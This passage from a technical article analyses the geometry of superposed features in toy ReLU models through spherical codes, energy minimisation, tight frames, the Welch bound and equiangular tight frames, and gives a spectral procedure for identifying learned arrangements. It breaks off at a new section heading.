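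Minimizing other kinds of energy can produce the same sort of arrangement. Dragnev and Musin proved that for m + 2 points in m dimensions, the logarithmic energy (the sum of −log‖x_i − x_j‖ over pairs) is lowest for two orthogonal simplices whose sizes are equal or differ by one. The same split gives the lowest two-active loss when features are always at full strength, because two simplices in k_1 and k_2 dimensions have a loss of 2 + 1/k_1 + 1/k_2, which is lowest when the dimensions are split as evenly as possible. When features have uniform strengths, the loss favors digons instead.

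### Charges and squared ReLU

At unit length and zero bias, the one-active loss sums ReLU(t)^2 over the inner products t, whereas the Coulomb energy of a pair is 1/√(2 − 2t). Both increase as two points separated by an acute angle move closer together. Squared ReLU is zero when t ≤ 0, so the loss is the same for every arrangement without acute angles. The Coulomb energy still distinguishes between these arrangements because charges repel each other at every distance. When two points meet, the Coulomb energy becomes infinite but squared ReLU only reaches 1, so two features can share a direction with finite loss.

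For seven points in three dimensions, the best arrangement depends on the criterion. Two candidates are the pentagonal bipyramid and an arrangement with one point at the pole, a ring of three points 78 degrees from the pole, and a second ring of three 133 degrees from the pole, rotated 60 degrees relative to the first.

| Criterion (lower is better) | Pentagonal bipyramid | Pole and two rings |
|---|---|---|
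| Largest inner product | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Coulomb energy | 14.453 | 14.510 |
| L_1, unit length and zero bias | 0.318 | 0.353 |
| L_1, bias that silences every leak | 0.132 | 0.083 |

The bipyramid has the lower Coulomb energy and the lower loss without a bias, because only five of its pairs of points form an acute angle, compared with twelve in the rings. The rings have the smaller maximum inner product, and therefore the lower loss with a bias that blocks every leak. Letting the strongest leaks through reduces both losses, to 0.079 for the bipyramid and below 0.06 for the rings, so the rings still have the lower loss. When only one feature is active at a time, then, a model with a bias is closer to the Tammes problem than to the Thomson problem. Elhage and colleagues nevertheless observed the bipyramid's feature dimensionalities, 2/5 and 1/2. Their inputs often had several active features,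 and in thirty dimensions pentagons and digons can form independently.

Eight points are a simpler case, because every criterion so far gives a square antiprism and only its height varies. Kryvonos and colleagues give 0.314 for the squared half-height under Coulomb energy and 0.319 under logarithmic energy, compared with 1/3 for the turned cube. The Coulomb antiprism has a feature dimensionality of 0.374, too close to 3/8 to distinguish on a plot.

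Predictions for larger models have to rely mostly on numerical records. According to Vahteristo, the spherical code problem has proved solutions for only 26 combinations of n and m with more than 2m points. A public table lists the best known code for each of the 29,670 such combinations with up to 1,024 points and between 3 and 32 dimensions. In October 2026, Vahteristo's solver improved 4,577 of these codes, about 15 percent. The solver minimizes a smooth substitute for the largest inner product, which counts many pairs at first and gradually gives more weight to the closest ones. For a rough forecast, one can look up c in the table and put it into c^2 (3 + c)/12, the loss per feature when a bias silences every leak. But the records are changing too quickly to count a trained model that differs from one of them as a failed prediction.

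### Universal optimality and the missing icosahedron

Some arrangements are optimal for a whole class of energy functions. Cohn and Kumar (2007), in *Universally optimal distribution of points on spheres*, call an arrangement universally optimal if it minimizes the energy for every completely monotonic function of the squared distance. Such a function decreases ever more slowly, and its derivatives of all orders exist and alternate in sign. Every inverse power of the distance is such a function.

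Under the main criterion, an arrangement is universally optimal if only k different distances occur between its points and averaging any polynomial of degree up to 2k − 1 over the points gives the same result as averaging it over the whole sphere. A simplex has one distance, so the averaging condition only requires the points to add up to zero. The orthoplex and the pentagon (on a circle) meet the criterion with two distances, and the icosahedron meets it with three. On the ordinary sphere, the criterion covers arrangements of 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 points. *Experimental study of energy-minimizing point configurations on spheres* notes that every universally optimal arrangement is also an optimal spherical code, but few optimal codes are universally optimal.

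The best arrangement of five points depends on the energy. If the energy is 1/distance^s, the triangular bipyramid is best up to s ≈ 15.05, and a pyramid with a square base is best beyond that. Melnyk, Knop and Smith noticed this switch in 1977, and *Five Point Energy Minimization 6* (Schwartz, 2024) completed part of the long proof. For eight points, Kryvonos and colleagues found counterexamples to Cohn and Woo's conjecture that every completely monotonic energy is minimized by some square antiprism.

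The theorem does not cover squared ReLU, because squared ReLU is not completely monotonic. As a function of squared distance r, it is (1 − r/2)^2 up to r = 2 and zero beyond that. Completely monotonic functions are analytic, and an analytic function that is zero on a whole interval is zero everywhere. Simplices and orthoplexes are still optimal for squared ReLU, because their loss is zero and no arrangement can do better.

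For twelve points, squared ReLU gives the same penalty to an icosahedron as to an octahedron with two features on each vertex. Each vertex of the icosahedron has five neighbours at an inner product of 1/√5, and the squares of these inner products add up to 1. In the doubled octahedron, each feature has one twin at an inner product of 1, so the sum is also 1. Inverse-power energies do distinguish the two arrangements. The icosahedron is the best arrangement of twelve points for all of them, while the octahedron's coinciding points have infinite Coulomb energy. Both arrangements have an L_1 of 4, whereas storing six features as an octahedron and dropping the other six gives only 2.

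An icosahedron would have a feature dimensionality of 3/12 = 1/4, and Elhage and colleagues reported no line at that value. The comparison without a bias does not explain why, because a bias that silences every leak reduces the icosahedron's L_1 from 4 to 0.69, well below the octahedron's 2. With such a bias, the loss per feature is c^2 (3 + c)/12, which is below 1/3, the loss from dropping a feature, for every c below 1. If inputs never had more than one active feature, a model would therefore lower its loss by storing every feature it could give its own direction. Inputs with several active features must be what limits the number.

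The same inputs probably also determine whether features beyond the limit of 2m form small blocks. In twelve dimensions, four icosahedra hold 48 vectors with a largest inner product of 0.45. Another set of 48 consists of the twelve coordinate axes, the twelve rows of a Hadamard matrix (a square array of +1s and −1s with perpendicular rows) scaled to length 1, and the negatives of all 24. It has the same feature dimensionality of 1/4, but its largest inner product is only 1/√12, or 0.29. With a silencing bias, its loss per lone feature is 0.023, compared with 0.057 for the icosahedra. Any thirty of these vectors also do slightly better than six pentagons, which hold thirty features in twelve dimensions with a largest inner product of 0.31. Yet trained models form pentagons. Each of the 48 vectors makes an acute angle with twelve others, compared with only two for each vector in a pentagon,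 so many more leaks can add up when several features are active at once.

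## Tight frames and equiangular lines: what frame theory predicts

Spherical codes limit only positive inner products, but negative ones also add to the loss when several features are active at once. Frame theory treats both signs alike. It gives the minimum total squared interference for n unit vectors in m dimensions, and a lower bound on their largest absolute inner product.

### Frames and tight frames

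Vectors w_1, …, w_n form a frame if there are positive constants A and B such that every vector h in the space satisfies

A‖h‖^2 ≤ Σ_i (h·w_i)^2 ≤ B‖h‖^2

In the toy model, h is the hidden vector and each h·w_i is a readout before the bias and the ReLU. Any finite set of vectors that spans the space is a frame. The sum of the squared readouts equals h^T W W^T h, so the best frame bounds A and B are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the frame operator W W^T.

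A frame is tight if A = B. The frame operator is then A times the identity, and the readouts return the hidden vector through the same kind of formula as an orthonormal basis:

h = (1/A) Σ_i (h·w_i) w_i

This recovers the m entries of h, but recovering the n features that produced h still requires sparsity. For unit vectors, the trace of the frame operator is n, so A = n/m.

Feature vectors "evenly fill the space" exactly when they form a tight frame. For a tight frame of n unit vectors in m dimensions, the denominator of D_i, w_i^T W W^T w_i, equals n/m, so every feature gets D_i = m/n, the number of dimensions divided by the number of features.

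Ivanov and colleagues prove a partial converse. Write F for the frame operator and suppose the vectors span the space. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

‖w_i‖^4 ≤ (w_i^T F w_i)(w_i^T F^(−1) w_i)

and therefore D_i ≤ w_i^T F^(−1) w_i. The right-hand sides add up to the trace of F^(−1)F, which is m. This is why the sum of the D_i cannot exceed m. It reaches m only if every w_i is an eigenvector of F. Vectors with different eigenvalues are then orthogonal, and those that share an eigenvalue form a tight frame for the subspace they span.

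In the triangular bipyramid, for example, the frame operator has eigenvalue 3/2 in the plane of the triangle and 2 along the digon. The five vectors together are therefore not a tight frame, although the triangle and the digon are each tight in their own subspace. The frame operator of thirty digons has eigenvalue 2 in every direction, so their sixty vectors form a single tight frame.

### The Welch bound

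The frame potential is the sum of the squares of all entries in the Gram matrix. John Benedetto and Matthew Fickus introduced it in 2003. Since W^T W and W W^T have the same nonzero eigenvalues, the frame potential is also the sum of the squared eigenvalues λ_1, …, λ_m of the frame operator. For unit vectors the eigenvalues add up to n, and m numbers with a fixed sum have the smallest sum of squares when they are all equal. Hence

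Σ_{i,j} (w_i·w_j)^2 ≥ n^2/m

with equality only for a tight frame.

The n diagonal entries contribute n to this sum. The average square of the other n(n − 1) entries is therefore at least (n − m)/(m(n − 1)), and the largest cannot be below the average:

max_{i≠j} |w_i·w_j| ≥ √((n − m)/(m(n − 1)))

The left-hand side is the coherence of the vectors, and the inequality is the Welch bound. *Tables of the existence of equiangular tight frames* (Fickus and Mixon, 2015) gives essentially this proof. Equality requires the frame to be tight and all the absolute inner products to be equal, which makes it an equiangular tight frame (ETF).

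In a tight frame of n unit vectors in m dimensions, the squared overlaps of each feature with all the others add up to n/m − 1. At two features per dimension, this total is 1 however the vectors are arranged, but the arrangement determines how many features contribute to it and the signs of their overlaps. In a digon, the whole total comes from one overlap of −1, while in an ETF all the other features contribute equally. The one-active loss of the ReLU model, at unit length and zero bias, includes only the squares of positive overlaps. In a regular pentagon, the total is 1.5, of which positive overlaps contribute only 0.19.

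An ETF cannot be nearly so lopsided unless it is small. The squared length of the sum of all n vectors cannot be negative, which limits how many of the inner products can be negative. If the coherence is c, the positive share is at least

(1/2)(1 − 1/(c(n − 1)))

For ten vectors in five dimensions this is one third, and for larger ETFs with n = 2m it approaches one half. Replacing some vectors with their negatives changes the signs but cannot get around the limit. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove a version for individual vectors. In an ETF with n = 2m, every vector except at most one has at least about a quarter of its inner products on each side of zero. The only ETFs with no positive inner products at all are orthonormal bases and simplices. (They also determine how many simultaneously active features an ETF can identify.)

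### How rare equiangular tight frames are

Orthonormal bases and simplices exist in every dimension. Other real ETFs are rare, for several reasons.

The number of vectors cannot exceed m(m + 1)/2. Each vector w_i gives a symmetric matrix w_i w_i^T. Every two of these matrices have inner product (w_i·w_j)^2 = c^2, so the matrices are linearly independent. They lie in the space of symmetric m-by-m matrices, which has m(m + 1)/2 dimensions, so there can be no more than that many. This allows at most three equiangular lines in a plane and six in three-dimensional space.

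Every ETF of n vectors in m dimensions, with n > m, has a Naimark complement, which is an ETF of n vectors in n − m dimensions. The rows of a tight W are orthogonal and equally long, so we can add n − m rows to make a square matrix whose rows are all orthogonal and equally long. The columns of the added block, rescaled to length 1, form the complement. The complement must also obey the size limit, so no ETF of five vectors exists in three dimensions, because its complement would be five equiangular lines in a plane.

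The remaining conditions come from graph theory. As Fickus, Jasper and Mixon (2026), in *The Singer–Zauner gap for equiangular tight frames*, explain, every real ETF corresponds to a strongly regular graph. In such a graph, all vertices have the same number of neighbours, and the number of neighbours that two vertices share depends only on whether they are joined. If n is neither m + 1 nor 2m, it follows that

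√(m(n − 1)/(n − m)) and √((n − m)(n − 1)/m)

must both be odd integers. If n = 2m, then m must be odd and 2m − 1 must be a sum of two squares. Complex ETFs have no such correspondence and fewer known restrictions. The 2026 paper adds one, that n cannot lie strictly between m^2 − m + 1 and m^2, with a proof that originated in an internal OpenAI model. The toy model's weights are real, so the stricter conditions apply to it.

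For m from 2 to 50, there are 20,776 combinations of m and n with n between m + 2 and m(m + 1)/2. Real ETFs exist for at least 32 of them, according to a count based on the June 2016 version of Fickus and Mixon's tables and later results for n = 2m. Three combinations that pass the integer conditions have since been ruled out, and the 2016 tables leave five unresolved.

The most recent addition to the 32 has 86 vectors in 43 dimensions. When n = 2m, an ETF is equivalent to a symmetric conference matrix, an n-by-n matrix C with zeros on the diagonal, ±1 elsewhere and C^2 = (n − 1)I. The ETF's Gram matrix is I + C/√(n − 1). *A symmetric conference matrix of order 86* (2026) gives such a matrix for n = 86, which had been the smallest undecided order.

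These conditions apply to the experiment with 400 features in thirty dimensions. Sixty vectors cannot form an ETF there, because 30 is even, and no other n above 31 meets the integer conditions for m = 30. The only real ETFs in thirty dimensions are therefore the orthonormal basis and the simplex of 31 vectors.

Dropping tightness helps only a little. The lines no longer have to fill the space evenly, but the largest equiangular set has 276 lines in every dimension from 24 to 41, so 400 features in 30 dimensions cannot be equiangular. In *Real equiangular lines in dimensions 18–20 and sharp fixed-angle bounds*, Djaljapayan, Liao and Yu (2026) worked with GPT-6 to settle the last open cases below dimension 42, showing that the maximum is 57 lines in 18 dimensions, 72 in 19 and 90 in 20.

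Some ETFs contain shapes that appear in the toy model. One example uses six coordinates, labelled with the six pairs that can be formed from the numbers 1 to 4. Each number belongs to three pairs, so it corresponds to three coordinates. The three-dimensional subspace they span contains a tetrahedron with corners (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1), all divided by √3. The four numbers give four tetrahedra and sixteen vectors. Corners of the same tetrahedron have inner product −1/3. Two different tetrahedra share exactly one coordinate, so their corners have inner product 1/3 or −1/3. The Welch bound for sixteen vectors in six dimensions is also 1/3, so the vectors form an ETF.

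This is a Steiner ETF. *Equiangular tight frames that contain regular simplices* (Fickus, Jasper and colleagues, 2017) describes this type as a disjoint union of simplices. The toy model's blocks are perpendicular, whereas these simplices span overlapping subspaces. Six dimensions have room for only two perpendicular tetrahedra, which represent eight features in total.

### Grassmannian packings

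Even when no ETF exists, some arrangement of n lines has the lowest possible coherence. Strohmer and Heath (2003), in *Grassmannian Frames with Applications to Coding and Communication*, call such an arrangement a Grassmannian frame, after the Grassmannian, the space of all subspaces of a given dimension (here, lines through the origin). If an ETF exists for a given n and m, it is a Grassmannian frame. Otherwise, the lowest coherence is above the Welch bound, and finding it is usually hard.

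The best n lines in a plane are evenly spaced, 180/n degrees apart. For five lines, the spacing is 36 degrees and the coherence is cos 36° = 0.809, well above the Welch bound of 0.612. The vectors of a regular pentagon lie on exactly these lines, so the pentagon is both the best spherical code and the best line packing for five vectors in a plane. The same is true of every regular polygon with an odd number of corners, but not of those with an even number, because their opposite corners lie on the same line.

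In three dimensions, the best packing of lines can meet one condition for an ETF and fail the other. Strohmer and Heath give two examples from Conway, Hardin and Sloane (1996). The best packing of five lines is equiangular but not tight. Any five of the six lines through opposite vertices of an icosahedron form such a packing, with a coherence of 1/√5, or 0.447, against a Welch bound of 0.408. The best packing of seven lines is tight but not equiangular. It consists of the three coordinate axes and the four long diagonals of a cube, and its coherence is 0.577, against a Welch bound of 0.471.

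### Six features in three dimensions

The smallest case in which an ETF is a direct alternative to a learned shape has six features in three dimensions. Choosing one vertex from each of the six opposite pairs of an icosahedron gives six unit vectors, any two of which have inner product ±1/√5. Their coherence of 0.447 equals the Welch bound, so they are an ETF and the best possible packing of six lines.

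The six vectors of an octahedron are also a tight frame, but they lie on only three lines. The table compares the two.

| | Octahedron | Six icosahedron diagonals |
|---|---|---|
| Feature dimensionality D_i | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Squared overlaps with other features, per feature | 1 | 1 |
| Sixth powers of the same overlaps, per feature | 1 | 0.04 |
| Coherence | 1 | 0.447 |
| Largest signed inner product | 0 | 0.447 |
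| L_1, unit length and zero bias | 0 | 0.667 |

The last two values for the icosahedron assume the best choice of vertices. Six unit vectors have fifteen pairs. If P of the inner products are positive and N are negative, the squared length of the vectors' sum is 6 + 2(P − N)/√5. This cannot be negative, so P is at least 5. The five vertices around the top of the icosahedron, together with the bottom vertex, reach this minimum because only neighbours in the ring meet at acute angles. The resulting one-active loss is 2/3, the same as for storing four features without positive interference and dropping the other two.

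A bias that removes the leaks would lower the icosahedron's one-active loss to about 0.29, but the octahedron has no one-active loss even without a bias. The octahedron also has a lower loss when two features are active. With unit-length vectors, zero bias and strengths uniform between 0 and 1, its three opposite pairs add 1 to the two-active loss, while the ETF's fifteen pairs add 1.70 before counting false signals at third outputs.

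Other losses rank the two arrangements differently. The quadratic model of Scherlis and colleagues depends only on the squared overlaps, so it does not distinguish them. The odd-power model of Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner penalizes sixth powers of the overlaps when its exponent is 3, which strongly favors the icosahedron. The training results match the ranking by ReLU loss, since the models on the plateau at 1/2 learned digons, the blocks of an octahedron. D_i would be 1/2 for either arrangement, so the evidence for digons comes from the weights rather than the plateau.

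### The learned shapes compared

The next table shows the results of the same tests for the learned shapes, with the six icosahedron diagonals for comparison. "Best" means best for the given number of vectors and dimensions.

| Shape | Tight? | Equiangular? | Best spherical code? | Best line packing? | Coherence | Welch bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes (only one line exists) | 1 | 1 |
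| Triangle | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Tetrahedron | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Pentagon | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 0.809 | 0.612 |
| Triangular bipyramid | No | No | Yes, tied | No | 1 | 0.408 |
| Octahedron | Yes | No | Yes | No | 1 | 0.447 |
| Pentagonal bipyramid | No | No | No | No | 1 | 0.471 |
| Square antiprism, turned cube | Yes | No | No | No | 0.805 | 0.488 |
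| Square antiprism, equal edges | No | No | Yes | No | 0.784 | 0.488 |
| Six icosahedron diagonals | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 0.447 | 0.447 |

Neither antiprism is a good line packing. Any eight of the ten long diagonals of a dodecahedron have a coherence of at most 0.745, which is lower than either antiprism's.

Simplices pass every test, so observing one is little evidence of which packing problem a model solves. The octahedron is more informative because it is the best spherical code but the worst line packing. Neither bipyramid is a tight frame as a whole, but the blocks that make it up are each tight. The loss separates over these blocks, so their eigenvalues don't need to match.

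### Symmetry and tightness

Most of the tight shapes in the table are tight because of their symmetry. Suppose that a rotation or reflection U permutes the vectors of a frame. Then

U F U^T = Σ_i (U w_i)(U w_i)^T = F

because the sum contains the same terms in a different order. U therefore commutes with F, which means that it maps each eigenspace of F to itself. A symmetry group is irreducible if no subspace except the origin and the whole space is mapped to itself by every member. When the group is irreducible, an eigenspace of F has to be the whole space, so F is a multiple of the identity and the frame is tight. This is a case of Schur's lemma.

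Rotating a pentagon by 72 degrees leaves no line in place, so every regular pentagon is tight. The symmetries of a tetrahedron, cube or octahedron preserve no line or plane either. The argument also works if a symmetry reverses some of the vectors, because w_i w_i^T is the same for w_i and −w_i. King (2026), in *k-Homogeneous Equiangular Tight Frames*, distinguishes the symmetries of a set of vectors from those of the lines through them. This distinction matters for the six icosahedron vectors chosen above, which have a preferred vertical axis even though their lines have all the symmetries of the icosahedron.

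A frame can be tight without this kind of symmetry. For example, two pairs of perpendicular unit vectors in a plane form a tight frame whatever the angle between the pairs. A frame can also fail to be tight even when all its vectors have the same surroundings, as with the square antiprism.

### The square antiprism

Every symmetry of a square antiprism maps its vertical axis and its horizontal plane to themselves, so its frame operator can have different eigenvalues for the axis and the plane. Let all eight vectors have length 1, and let t be the squared height of each vertex above or below the centre. The eigenvalue along the axis is the sum of the squared heights, 8t. The squared horizontal lengths add up to 8(1 − t), split equally between two perpendicular directions, so the eigenvalue for the plane is 4(1 − t). The two eigenvalues are equal only when t = 1/3, which is the value of t for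 the turned cube.

The feature dimensionality is

D_i = 1/(8t^2 + 4(1 − t)^2)

which reaches its maximum of 3/8 at t = 1/3. The antiprism with equal edges has t = 1/(1 + 2√2), or 0.261, so it is not tight, although all eight of its vertices have the same surroundings.

The inner products between vertices also depend on the height. Each vertex has inner product t with its two neighbours on the same face and 2t − 1 with the opposite corner of that face. It has inner product −t + (1 − t)/√2 with two vertices of the other face and −t − (1 − t)/√2 with the remaining two. Each criterion in the table gives a different height.

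| Criterion that the height optimizes | Squared height t | D_i | Squared positive inner products, per vertex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest inner product (equal edges) | 0.261 | 0.366 | 0.273 |
| L_1, unit length and zero bias | 0.308 | 0.374 | 0.255 |
| Coulomb energy | 0.314 | 0.374 | 0.256 |
| Frame potential (tight) | 0.333 | 0.375 | 0.260 |

An ordinary cube is also tight and has a D_i of 3/8, so the frame potential does not explain why a model would turn one face. The explanation is that turning it reduces positive interference. In a cube, each vertex has an inner product of 1/3 with three neighbours, and the squares of these add up to 0.333. Turning the top face replaces the neighbour on the other face with two vertices whose inner products are 0.14, which lowers the sum to 0.260. The squared inner products with all other vertices still total 5/3, but more of that total comes from negative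 inner products.

The square antiprism is a tight frame at only one height, although Ivanov and colleagues include it among the shapes that their theorem describes as tight frames. The theorem assumes that the D_i add up to exactly m, which is 3 here. The sum is 2.99 for the antiprism that minimizes L_1 and 2.93 for the one with equal edges, so a sum close to 3 does not establish that a trained antiprism is tight.

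The height of a trained antiprism could be informative because the criteria favor different heights. When one feature is active at a time, a bias that removes every leak favors equal edges, while the loss without a bias favors t = 0.308. When many features are active, positive and negative overlaps both add to the noise through their squares, which favors the tight antiprism. So t should rise as the data becomes denser, at least while the model still learns antiprisms.

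Two square antiprisms in perpendicular subspaces hold sixteen features in six dimensions, the same number as the ETF built from four tetrahedra. If the antiprisms are tight, every feature in either arrangement has a D_i of 3/8. The ETF is a much better line packing, with a coherence of 0.333 compared with 0.805. But each ETF vector has a positive inner product with six of the other fifteen, and the squares of these six products add up to 0.667, over two and a half times the sum for the antiprisms. With unit lengths and no bias, the ReLU model therefore has a lower one-active loss with the two antiprisms than with the ETF, even though the ETF reaches the Welch bound.

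## Identifying the arrangement in a trained model

Every feature has a D_i of 3/8 both in two tight square antiprisms and in the sixteen-vector ETF built from tetrahedra, so a plot of feature dimensionalities looks the same for both. To find out which arrangement a model has learned, one has to examine W. Its columns are in an arbitrary order, training leaves the hidden space in an arbitrary rotation, and many columns may belong to features that the model never learned.

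### The procedure

1. Compute the squared length of every column of W, and drop the features whose squared length is close to 0.
2. Compute the Gram matrix and the D_i of the rest. Values near 3/4, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 or 3/8 suggest candidate shapes.
3. Add up the D_i and compare the total with the rank of W, which is normally m.
4. Find the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the frame operator W W^T. Treat eigenvalues that nearly agree as one eigenvalue with a larger eigenspace.
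5. For each feature, compute the share of its squared length that lies in each eigenspace. If one share is close to 1, assign the feature to that eigenspace.
6. Within each eigenspace, link every two features whose inner product is not close to 0. The connected groups are the orthogonal blocks. Compare the inner products inside each block with those of the candidate shapes.

Steps 3 to 5 follow the spectral method of Ivanov and colleagues. Step 6 uses the idea behind the graph drawings in *Toy Models of Superposition*, where two groups of features are disconnected exactly when they belong to different blocks. This step needs a cutoff for "close to 0". Among the five learned shapes in the first table, the smallest nonzero inner product at unit length is the antiprism's 0.14, so a cutoff of about 0.1 keeps every real link if the noise in the weights is smaller than that.

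### A triangle and a digon

Ivanov and colleagues illustrate the method with five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in the horizontal plane, and heads and tails form a digon on the vertical axis:

- rock (1/2, √3/2, 0)
- paper (1/2, −√3/2, 0)
- scissors (−1, 0, 0)
- heads (0, 0, 1)
- tails (0, 0, −1)

In this order, the two blocks appear as squares along the diagonal of the Gram matrix. In another order, the same inner products look like this:

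| | rock | heads | paper | tails | scissors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rock | 1 | 0 | −1/2 | 0 | −1/2 |
| heads | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| paper | −1/2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1/2 |
| tails | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| scissors | −1/2 | 0 | −1/2 | 0 | 1 |

The squares have disappeared, although the geometry is the same. A reader can still find the two groups by eye with five features, but not with a thousand.

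The frame operator doesn't have this problem. Shuffling the features multiplies W on the right by a permutation matrix P. The Gram matrix becomes P^T W^T W P, with its rows and columns rearranged, whereas the frame operator becomes W P P^T W^T, which equals W W^T because P P^T is the identity. Put differently, the frame operator is the sum of the matrices w_i w_i^T, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Here it is

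W W^T = diag(3/2, 3/2, 2)

This is the triangular bipyramid again, with eigenvalues of 3/2 for the triangle and 2 for the digon. Rotating the hidden space would make this matrix non-diagonal, but its eigenvalues would stay the same and its eigenvectors would rotate with the features.

Each of the five vectors lies wholly in one eigenspace, so step 5 gives shares of exactly 1 and 0. In general a vector can have a part in several eigenspaces. Ivanov and colleagues call the list of its shares the feature's spectral measure, and they show that

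D_i = ‖w_i‖^2 / (average eigenvalue, weighted by the shares)

For a feature in a single eigenspace, the average is the eigenvalue λ, so D_i = ‖w_i‖^2/λ. This gives 1/(3/2) = 2/3 for the triangle and 1/2 for the digon. As a graphical check, one can plot D_i against squared length. The features of one eigenspace should fall on a straight line through the origin with slope 1/λ.

Eigenvalues depend on the lengths of the vectors, but the D_i of a regular shape do not. A pentagon of unit vectors has eigenvalue 5/2. Chen and colleagues found that the best length for inputs with one active feature is 1.170, which raises the pentagon's eigenvalue to 3.42. A list of eigenvalues is therefore hard to match to shapes without knowing the lengths.

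Shuffling the features is a problem only when inspecting a plot of the Gram matrix by eye, because the linking in step 6 finds the same groups in any order. The frame operator's advantage is its smaller size. For 1,024 features in 16 dimensions, it has 256 entries, while the Gram matrix has about a million.

### Leverage scores and the sum of the D_i

In a comment published with *Toy Models of Superposition*, Fred Zhang, a PhD student at Berkeley, explained why the D_i of well-packed features add up to about m. The explanation uses leverage scores, which numerical analysts use to decide which rows of a very tall matrix to keep when they approximate it by a smaller one. If the rows are the representation vectors, the leverage score of feature i is

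τ_i = max_u (w_i·u)^2 / Σ_j (w_j·u)^2

where u ranges over all unit vectors.

Reading the hidden vector h along the direction u gives the number u·h, which contains a contribution from every feature. When features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the ratio is the share of this number's variance that comes from feature i. This share is also the squared correlation between u·h and the feature. The leverage score is the largest ratio that any direction can achieve.

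The toy model reads feature i along w_i, and setting u = w_i/‖w_i‖ makes the ratio equal D_i. Since τ_i is the largest value of the ratio over all directions, D_i ≤ τ_i.

To find this largest value, write F for the frame operator and assume that it is invertible. (If it isn't, the same argument works inside the subspace that the vectors span.) The denominator of the ratio is u^T F u. Substituting u = F^(−1/2) v, and letting v have any length since the ratio does not depend on it, gives

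(F^(−1/2) w_i · v)^2 / ‖v‖^2

which is largest when v points along F^(−1/2) w_i. The maximum is τ_i = w_i^T F^(−1) w_i, the same upper bound on D_i that the previous section took from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The leverage scores therefore add up to the rank of W, and the sum of the D_i cannot exceed it. The best direction for reading feature i is F^(−1) w_i, so the two sums are equal only if this is parallel to w_i for every learned feature, which is the eigenvector condition again.

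Zhang's condition for efficient packing was that the vectors are spread evenly in all directions, as in a simplex. This is sufficient but not necessary. The triangle and digon together are not evenly spread, because their eigenvalues differ, but their D_i still add up to 3.

Scherlis and colleagues also considered the leverage score τ_i as an alternative definition of capacity. The leverage scores sum to the rank of W whatever the arrangement, so their total can't be used to identify the geometry. The informative quantity is the gap between τ_i and the capacity D_i for each feature.

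### What saturation implies

When the D_i add up to the rank of W, Ivanov and colleagues say that the model has saturated its capacity. Each feature then lies in one eigenspace, and the features in each eigenspace form a tight frame. Scherlis and colleagues proved an earlier form of this result in 2022, showing that the sum reaches its limit only if W splits into perpendicular blocks, each of them tight. The same structure appears in frame theory. Mixon, Needham and colleagues (2021), in *Three proofs of the Benedetto-Fickus theorem*, show that a set of unit vectors is a critical point of the frame potential, meaning that small movements of the vectors do not change the potential to first order, exactly when every vector is an eigenvector of the frame operator. *Optimization and the Topology of Spaces of Parseval Frames* (2025) uses the term "blockwise tight frame" for a frame that splits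 into perpendicular groups, each tight for its own span.

A critical point of the frame potential need not be a minimum, and here it often isn't. The triangle and digon together have a frame potential of 8.5, while five unit vectors that form a tight frame in three dimensions have 25/3, or about 8.33. Mixon and colleagues prove that unit vectors at any critical point other than a global minimum can always be moved to lower the frame potential. A model that minimized the frame potential would therefore not stay at a triangle and a digon. If a trained model does stay there, the reason must be something the ReLU loss adds, above all its different treatment of positive and negative overlaps.

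### The sweep

The theorems assume saturation, which has to be tested in trained models. Ivanov and colleagues did 3,200 runs with 1,024 equally important and equally sparse features, using two random seeds for each combination of 32 hidden sizes (16 to 512 dimensions) and 50 sparsities (0 to 0.99). They plot the sum of the D_i for every run and describe its ratio to m as "slightly below 1", but do not quantify the gap.

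The gap depended on sparsity. Features concentrated in single eigenspaces at low sparsity, but at high sparsity some spread across several, and the linear relation between D_i and squared length was less exact. W kept its full rank, so the shortfall came from features that straddled eigenspaces, not from unused dimensions. Ivanov and colleagues attribute the difference to stronger interference on dense data, which forces features into tighter configurations.

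Another possible reason is that the model has too few features, since Henighan and Olah saw cleaner shapes when more features shared the space. A model with 512 dimensions and 1,024 features has only two features per dimension, and it could store more if the data were very sparse. Comparing the gap at 16 and 512 dimensions for the same sparsity would test this.

In an appendix, Ivanov and colleagues bound how many features can straddle eigenspaces when the sum of the D_i is nearly m. If the sum is a fraction ε below the rank, features whose D_i is below their leverage score by a fraction of at least t account for at most ε/t of the total leverage. For example, if the sum is 1 percent low, features that fall short by 10 percent or more account for at most a tenth of the total leverage.

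But a feature can straddle two eigenspaces and hardly fall short at all. If all the eigenvalues it touches lie between a and b, the same appendix shows that its shortfall is at most

((b − a)/(b + a))^2

For the triangle's 3/2 and the digon's 2, this is 1/49, so a feature split equally between the triangle's plane and the digon's line would lose only 2 percent of its leverage. Even if the eigenvalues ranged from the tetrahedron's 4/3 to the antiprism's 8/3, the sum could not fall more than 11 percent below m. A sum slightly below m is therefore weak evidence that features sit in separate eigenspaces. The shares computed in step 5 are better evidence because they directly measure how features spread across eigenspaces.

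It also helps to know what vectors without any structure would give. Two random unit vectors in m dimensions have an average squared inner product of 1/m, so for N random vectors the sum of the D_i is roughly

m × N/(N + m − 1)

For random directions, this is about 67 percent of m with two features per dimension, 83 percent with five, and 91 percent with ten. It would be 98.6 percent if a model stored all 1,024 features in 16 dimensions. Near-saturation is therefore a meaningful finding when a model stores two or three features per dimension, but it is almost automatic when the model stores dozens.

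The dense end of the sweep also calls for caution, because any m perpendicular directions in input space work equally well there. The rows of W are then perpendicular and equally long, so the frame operator is a multiple of the identity and the D_i add up to exactly m, even though the features are not arranged as a polytope.

No one has derived saturation from the ReLU loss. Ivanov and colleagues show that if a tight arrangement is symmetric enough and all features are equally sparse, gradient descent does not move features from one eigenspace to another. Such arrangements are therefore fixed points for the eigenspaces. They do not show that training reaches these arrangements, or that a model would return to one after a small disturbance.

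### Arrangements with the same spectrum

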